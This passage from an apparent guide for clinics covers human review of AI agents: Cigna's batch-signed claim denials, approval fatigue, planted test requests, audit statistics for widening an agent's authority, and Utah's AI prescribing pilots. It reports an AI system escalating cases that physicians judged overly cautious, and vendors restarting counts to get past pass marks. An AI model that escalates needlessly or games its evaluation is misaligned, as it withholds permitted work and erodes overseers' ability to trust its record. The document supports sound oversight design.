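The best-known example of a formal review with little content comes from Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

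The system, called PXDX, was ordinary software that checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor as a denial. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna called medically unnecessary, though the test had found a deficiency. He appealed to Cigna, which upheld its decision, and then to an outside reviewer, who read his records seven months after the test and found it justified. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal.

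Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to call the system a way for doctors to reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that two members of Cigna health plans later sued the company over the system. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said the technology checks the coding of common, low-cost procedures.

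If the reporting is right, the main fault lay in the design of the work. The doctors received decisions software had already made, without the files they needed to disagree. They could accept dozens at once, and a monthly scorecard showed how many cases each had handled. A clinic could repeat this fault on a small scale by giving a biller a list of waivers, an "accept all" button and a daily target.

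### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking for fewer approvals has the best support. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests piled up, and Claude Code's users rejected 39% of whole plans, which are rarer and larger decisions, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of this difference may be because people have more opinions about plans, or because the plans were worse. But it suggests that people do push back when a request seems worth their attention.

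A clinic can reduce approvals without giving the agent more discretion:

- Software can reject requests that can't succeed, such as a write-off while a claim is still open, before they reach anyone.
- If a patient asks for help with three balances, the biller can decide on all three together and see the total.
- Recording when each block-out reopens spares the schedule manager some requests.

The queue shouldn't have an "always allow" button. In Claude Code, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad type of command. A tired clinic reviewer might do the same, and so change a rule that isn't hers to change.

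To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the clinic occasionally adds a false request to the queue, such as a hardship form with another person's pay stub. The program makes sure that approving it has no effect. Anthropic's study shows that planted requests can reveal a problem that approval rates don't. It didn't test whether people become more careful when they know that some requests are planted, though that seems likely.

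A small clinic can get only a rough estimate of how good its reviewers are. If they catch 34 of 40 planted errors, that result is as uncertain as the one for the alert in the Shenzhen trial, which was also 34 of 40. The clinic should tell staff in advance that the tests exist, and when someone misses one, it should first look at the screen and the workload. If it punishes people for misses, they may start refusing good requests to be safe.

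Requiring a reason for each approval has weaker support, because neither the Anthropic study nor the Cigna reporting tested it. The requirement is meant to make reviewers look at the facts before deciding, but a reviewer can also type "OK" fifty times. It would be better to ask for a detail she can find only by looking, such as the monthly income on the pay stub or the reason Dr. Lee closed the time. A signature alone is weaker evidence of review, and El Arab and colleagues point out that having a nurse at the end of a process doesn't show that the review was informed, timely or independent.

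A limit on approvals per hour is also untested. A clinic can't take its limit from the drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's study, because a permission request for a command takes seconds to read and a waiver takes minutes. It can base the limit on how long a proper review takes. At five minutes each, one person can review at most 12 requests an hour, compared with 3,000 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. If she also answers the phone, she can review perhaps six.

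When a reviewer reaches the limit, further requests should go to a second person or wait, with a new deadline for the patient. A clinic that reaches its limit every day needs more reviewers or fewer requests that require approval. Forcing the reviewer to wait a minute before she can click "accept" wouldn't help much, since she could spend that minute on something else.

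## Measuring error rates and changing an action's tier

Most of the numbers a clinic uses to set its first tiers are guesses, because nobody has yet counted how often its agent is wrong. After a few weeks of calls, the clinic can start replacing the guesses with counts. It first needs a definition of an error that two people would apply the same way.

### What counts as an error

An action is an error if a careful staff member with the same call and records would not have taken it under the clinic's written rules. Choosing either of two acceptable slots isn't an error, even if the receptionist would have picked the other one.

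| Error | Example | Where it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The agent moves the visit of another woman with the same name | A complaint, or a patient who arrives without a booking |
| Wrong date | The caller means Friday the 9th and the agent books the 16th | The recording of the call |
| Wrong visit type | A new patient gets a 20-minute follow-up slot | The doctor's day, which runs late |
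| Wrong amount | The agent refunds $50 when the patient overpaid by $15 | A check of the account |
| Missed escalation | The agent moves a wound check past the surgeon's date without asking | The recording and the surgeon's order |
| Needless escalation | The agent asks the lead scheduler about an ordinary open slot | The approval queue |

The missed-escalation rate should be calculated as a share of the calls that should have gone to a person. If 20 out of 500 calls should have gone to a person and the agent handled four of them itself, it missed 20% of escalations. Dividing by all 500 calls would give 0.8%, which understates how often the agent fails to escalate when it should.

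The clinic should also report missed and needless escalations separately from wrong actions. An agent that passed every call to the front desk would never book a wrong date, so it could get an excellent combined score while doing no useful work. Each error needs a severity grade, since otherwise a visit booked ten minutes too short would count the same as one booked for the wrong patient.

### How to find errors

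The error rate should come from random audits. A program draws actions from the log, including those from nights and weekends. It also draws a separate sample of whole calls, including those that ended without any change, because a missed escalation may leave no action to audit. The auditor listens to the recording and reads the records, writes down what the agent should have done, and only then looks at what it did. If she opens the booking first, she may look for reasons it was right. At five minutes each, 100 audits take a little over eight hours.

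Other signals cover every action, so they can reveal errors that a sample misses:

- Reversals. Staff or patients undo many changes within days, often because the patient's plans have changed. Staff should record a reason, with "agent error" as one of the options.
- Complaints. They mostly concern errors that hurt the patient.
- Denied claims. They arrive weeks later, and many have nothing to do with the agent. The clinic can compare them with the denial rate for similar claims before the agent started.

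These signals show what kinds of error occur, but they can't be added to the audit's count. Suppose the auditor finds two errors in 300 randomly chosen moves, and three patients complain about other errors among the month's 6,000 moves. The best estimate of the error rate is still 2 in 300, or about 0.7%, not 5 in 300 or 5 in 6,000. The clinic can use the three complaints to decide where to look next.

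Auditors miss some errors. If they catch 80%, a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.25%. Two auditors can check some of the same calls separately to see how often they disagree.

### Why the acceptance rate is not an accuracy rate

For an action in the approve-first tier, the software can easily report the share of proposals that staff accept. This share can differ from the agent's accuracy because staff may accept wrong proposals. In the illustration below, the agent proposes 1,000 moves, 50 of them wrong, and staff reject none of the correct ones.

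| Reviewer | Acceptance rate | Wrong moves that reach the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 96% | 10 |
| Catches 20% | 99% | 40 |
| Catches none | 100% | 50 |

The agent is equally accurate in all three rows, but its acceptance rate is highest with the reviewer who catches nothing. Because approval fatigue makes people accept more over time, the rate can rise for months while the agent's accuracy stays the same. A clinic that used this rate to decide which actions to promote would remove review soonest where reviewers had already stopped catching errors.

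The rate can also be too low, for example if a schedule manager rejects a correct proposal because the doctor has just changed her plans. It leaves out every case in which the agent should have asked for approval but didn't, since those never reach the queue.

### Moving a visit through four stages

The action in this example is "move a follow-up visit to a date no later than the clinician asked for." Later dates still need the clinician's approval, no matter how good the agent's record becomes. CareConnect, the scheduling agent built on GPT-4o, failed more than one in ten scripted changes and cancellations, so a clinic has reason to give its agent no authority at all to begin with.

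Receptionists take calls and reschedule visits as usual. The agent receives the same conversation and independently records what it would have done, but nobody sees its proposal until the receptionist has finished. If their decisions differ, another person judges which was right without knowing who made each choice.

Suppose the agent and the receptionist differ on 12 of 100 appointment moves. The third person might find the agent wrong in three, the receptionist wrong in four, and both choices acceptable in five. This also gives the clinic an estimate of its own staff's errors, which it probably never had before. The clinic should check some of the 88 agreed moves as well, since the agent and the receptionist may both have misheard the same date. This stage can't show how well the agent runs a conversation, because the receptionist asked the questions.

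**Approve first.** The agent now handles the calls, and a scheduler approves or rejects each move. An auditor separately listens to a random sample of the calls to check for errors. The audit gives the error rate, and comparing the auditor's findings with the scheduler's decisions shows what share of the errors the scheduler caught.

In the act-then-check tier, staff now review each rescheduled appointment on the day the agent moves it. Random audits continue because a reviewer who sees only the schedule can't tell when the agent misunderstood the request, such as when the patient meant a different Friday.

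**Act alone.** Only the random audits remain, at, say, 100 moves every quarter.

### How many cases are enough

If an agent's true error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 moves in a row contain no error is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean record of 300 moves would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or more. Statisticians call 1% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n cases with no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

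| Errors found | In 100 cases | In 300 cases | In 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Two errors in 300 is a measured rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.1%. The clinic should compare that upper bound with its target. For moving a visit, a 1% target is reasonable under the earlier cost test. At that rate, if each error loses $300 and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, approval saves an average of $2.40 per move and costs $3.

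The pass marks can become stricter as staff check less. These are illustrative:

| Change of stage | Cases | Errors allowed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions to approve first | 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| Approve first to act then check | 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Act then check to act alone | 628 | 2 | 1.0% |

The last test could also require 299 cases with no errors, which gives the same bound in less than half the time, but a good agent would often fail it. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% has a 41% chance of passing this version and a 71% chance of passing the one that allows two errors in 628 cases. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing either.

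If there are ten such moves each working day and every one is audited, the three tests take about five months. The bounds assume that later calls resemble earlier ones and that errors are independent. But one misread rule can cause ten errors in a day, so 628 cases spread over three months are better evidence than the same number from two busy weeks.

A small clinic handles too few cases to measure the rate of rare, severe errors, such as missed emergencies. Even showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or 12 years at ten per working day. The clinic therefore can't use an agent's good record to justify autonomy for such actions and has to keep its fixed limits on them.

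Pooled data from a vendor's other customers can help measure errors that don't depend on the clinic, such as failing to recognize chest pain. They are of little use for measuring whether the agent follows this clinic's own rules. Scripted test calls can also provide more examples of rare cases than real calls do. If the agent handles 300 different scripted emergencies correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is 1% for emergencies like those in the scripts, though real callers may describe theirs differently.

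### When to move an action back

The clinic needs a rule for moving an action out of the act-alone tier. If the target error rate is 1%, the clinic could move the action back one tier when it finds four or more errors in a random sample of 100 instances of that action.

| True error rate | Chance of four or more errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | 35% |
| 5% | 74% |

The rule rarely flags an agent that meets the target and usually flags one whose error rate has risen to 5%, but it is less reliable at detecting a smaller rise. Combining the last three samples makes a smaller rise easier to detect. Eight or more errors in 300 would occur about 1% of the time at a true error rate of 1%, but 68% of the time at 3%.

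More frequent audits produce more false alarms. If the clinic audits 100 moves every month, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 20% chance of triggering the four-error rule at least once in a year. That is tolerable because a false alarm only means some extra review until the clinic has looked into it.

Checking results repeatedly does more harm when it can lead to more authority. Suppose a clinic requires a batch of 300 cases without an error, discards any batch that has one and starts another. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 45% chance of producing at least one clean batch in 12 tries. The risk is smaller if the clinic promotes the agent at 299 cases with no errors, at 473 with no more than one, or at 628 with no more than two. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each test alone, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of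 the three. The clinic should choose the number of cases in advance and decide once, when it reaches that number.

Some events should withdraw authority immediately, whatever the rate:

- The agent changes the wrong patient's record or discloses it to a caller.
- It carries on with a booking after the caller reports an emergency symptom.
- It makes a change that its login should have blocked.
- It promises a patient that the clinic will forgive a balance.

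Staff switch off that type of action, search the log for similar cases and contact the patients affected. When they switch the action back on, they place it in a lower tier and reset its count to zero. If the agent made a change that its login should have blocked, the permissions have failed too, so the clinic should switch off every action that relies on them until someone finds the fault.

### Languages and patient groups

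An agent can have a low average error rate and still work badly for one group of callers. Suppose the clinic audits 300 moves and finds four errors, a rate of 1.3%. If 270 of those moves came from calls in English, with one error, and 30 came from calls in Spanish, with three, the error rates are 0.4% and 10%. Even if all 30 Spanish calls had been handled correctly, the upper bound on the error rate for Spanish calls would be 9.5%, too high to justify letting the agent act alone on them.

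A random sample of all calls will rarely include enough from a small group to measure that group's error rate. The clinic can audit 100 calls in each main language, then weight the results by each language's share of calls to get the overall rate. A clinic that gets few calls in a language may need a year to collect 100, and can use scripted calls in that language until then. Other groups worth checking are older callers, people with speech impairments, and relatives who call for a patient.

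If the agent makes more errors in Spanish than in English, the clinic can keep Spanish calls in a stricter tier while it fixes the problem. Spanish-speaking callers would then wait for approval while English speakers get an immediate answer, so a bilingual staff member should review their requests quickly or take the calls directly.

### Changes that restart the count

An error rate describes one agent working with one set of rules, so after a substantial change to either, the old cases no longer count toward a promotion.

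| Change | What to restart |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Every action |
| A new prompt | Every action the new wording could affect |
| New visit types or a new schedule template | Scheduling actions |
| A new payer rule on referrals or patients' shares | Billing actions and visits that need a referral |
| A new language or group of callers | Actions for those callers |

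After a substantial change to the agent's model or prompt, the clinic reruns its test cases, moves the affected actions back one tier, and restarts its error count. A small correction, such as new parking directions, needs only the test cases. The contract should require the vendor to announce model and prompt changes in advance, and the log should record the agent's version with each action, because otherwise the clinic may combine results from two different versions in one error rate.

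Discussing Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello said vendors may be able to change a tool substantially after adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Even an improvement can make the clinic's measured error rate outdated. If a vendor makes an overcautious agent act more often, the agent will handle cases it used to escalate, which the old error rate doesn't cover.

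Vendors can also use restarts to get around the pass mark. A vendor that fixes each error and declares a new version gets another chance at a clean record every time, like the clinic that discards failed batches. A clinic can limit the number of attempts, for example to two a year for each action.

### A hospital billing sequence

Published schemes for widening an agent's authority are rare. *From Claim Status to Payment with AI Agents in Hospital A/R*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, gives one for unpaid insurance claims. The article is marked "Sponsored" and has no byline, so it is closer to marketing than to a hospital's account of its own practice.

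From the first day in this sequence, the agent may retrieve a claim's status, reconcile conflicting reports and classify the claim without review. A person approves actions that change the claim, such as resubmitting it or starting an appeal, until error rates "consistently meet predetermined thresholds." The hospital then stops reviewing specific actions one at a time, starting with two or three groups of insurers and claims whose paperwork is consistent.

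Recording a baseline and then widening authority one action at a time is sensible, but the article gives no thresholds, sample sizes or rule for taking authority back. It recommends five measures for executives, including the share of work the agent completes alone, the minutes of human review per 100 automated steps, and the cash collected per account. None of the five is an error rate, and a hospital could improve the first two by reviewing less of the agent's work.

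Classification also needs more caution than the sequence provides. If the agent labels an appealable denial as final, staff might not see the case until the appeal deadline has passed. Random audits of the agent's classifications should therefore begin on the first day.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The most detailed public scheme comes from clinical care. The AI company Doctronic has a system that renews prescriptions for common medicines. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

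The official text is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft." It sets three phases that closely match the last three stages of moving a visit:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
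2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists several measures, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports, and either side can end the arrangement at any time.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the pilot's staged design, under which human review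 becomes "episodic rather than continuous."

That objection applies to any act-alone tier. Sampling can estimate how often an agent is wrong, but it can't protect a patient whose case nobody checks. That may be acceptable when the agent moves a follow-up by two days, but for a drug renewal it depends much more on what the rare errors are.

### What the first five months showed

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest to a physician. Out of every 100 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

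| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Found it overly cautious | 9 |

The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. These figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

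The rise in agreement from 91% to 97% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published account describes a second opinion only for cases where the first physician hesitated. The extra review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have found problems among the renewals that the first one accepted. The physicians also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a question that it failed to ask.

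The 91% figure is a rate of agreement between the reviewers and the system, so the other 9% aren't necessarily errors. Physicians often disagree among themselves, and according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, the reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. A clinic can measure how often its own staff agree by having two schedulers decide the same 50 requests separately. If they agree on only 90%, requiring 98% agreement from the agent would hold it to a higher standard than the staff.

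After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot's official page. Doctronic graded the disagreements by risk and rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate." An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses. The state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and has since started an independent evaluation.

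Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. That could help patients, but such a change should restart the count.

### Changes to the pilot

The state later tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure pills could have led to less supervision of antidepressant renewals. A clinic makes the same mistake if it reduces supervision of rescheduling because an agent has a good record on new bookings.

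Press accounts of the rules have differed from the signed agreement. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported the count of 250 per medication class, but the agreement had one count for all patients. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients' renewals. A clinic that copies a staged scheme should use the signed text.

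Physicians still had to approve every prescription renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The pilot's initial term was due to end that month, and the pilot could continue only if the state extended it.

### Stricter pass marks in later pilots

Utah's later agreements include numbers. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the thresholds for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the app's patient numbers, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives its pass marks.

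| Pilot | Review before issue | Review afterwards | Later samples | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Ongoing, size not given | Over 98% agreement, then 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

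A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that rules out automatic treatment. Counting hard stops separately makes them a pass-or-fail gate, like the gates Lonkar proposes for critical errors.

These pass marks apply to the measured rates, so the true rates could be worse. Legion could pass its first test with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. Five disagreements among Nolla's first 100 patients would be compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. If only ten of those patients had a condition that required a hard stop, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% even if all ten were caught.

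Doctronic's 91% would fail both companies' tests, and its 97% would pass only Nolla's. So before a clinic starts counting errors, it has to decide whose judgment settles a disagreement.

Utah also requires Nolla and a physical therapy pilot to return to human review of every case after a severe harm, a critical system failure or a data breach, which the company must report to the state within 24 hours. In all its clinical pilots, the state requires companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Clinics should check that their own contracts do the same, because a vendor that earns a fee for each call its agent completes alone has a reason to keep calls that should go to staff.

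No clinic appears to have published an agent's scheduling or billing error rates from before and after a change of tier. Doctronic's pilot could have provided the closest comparison, but the reports up to October 2026 cover only its first phase.
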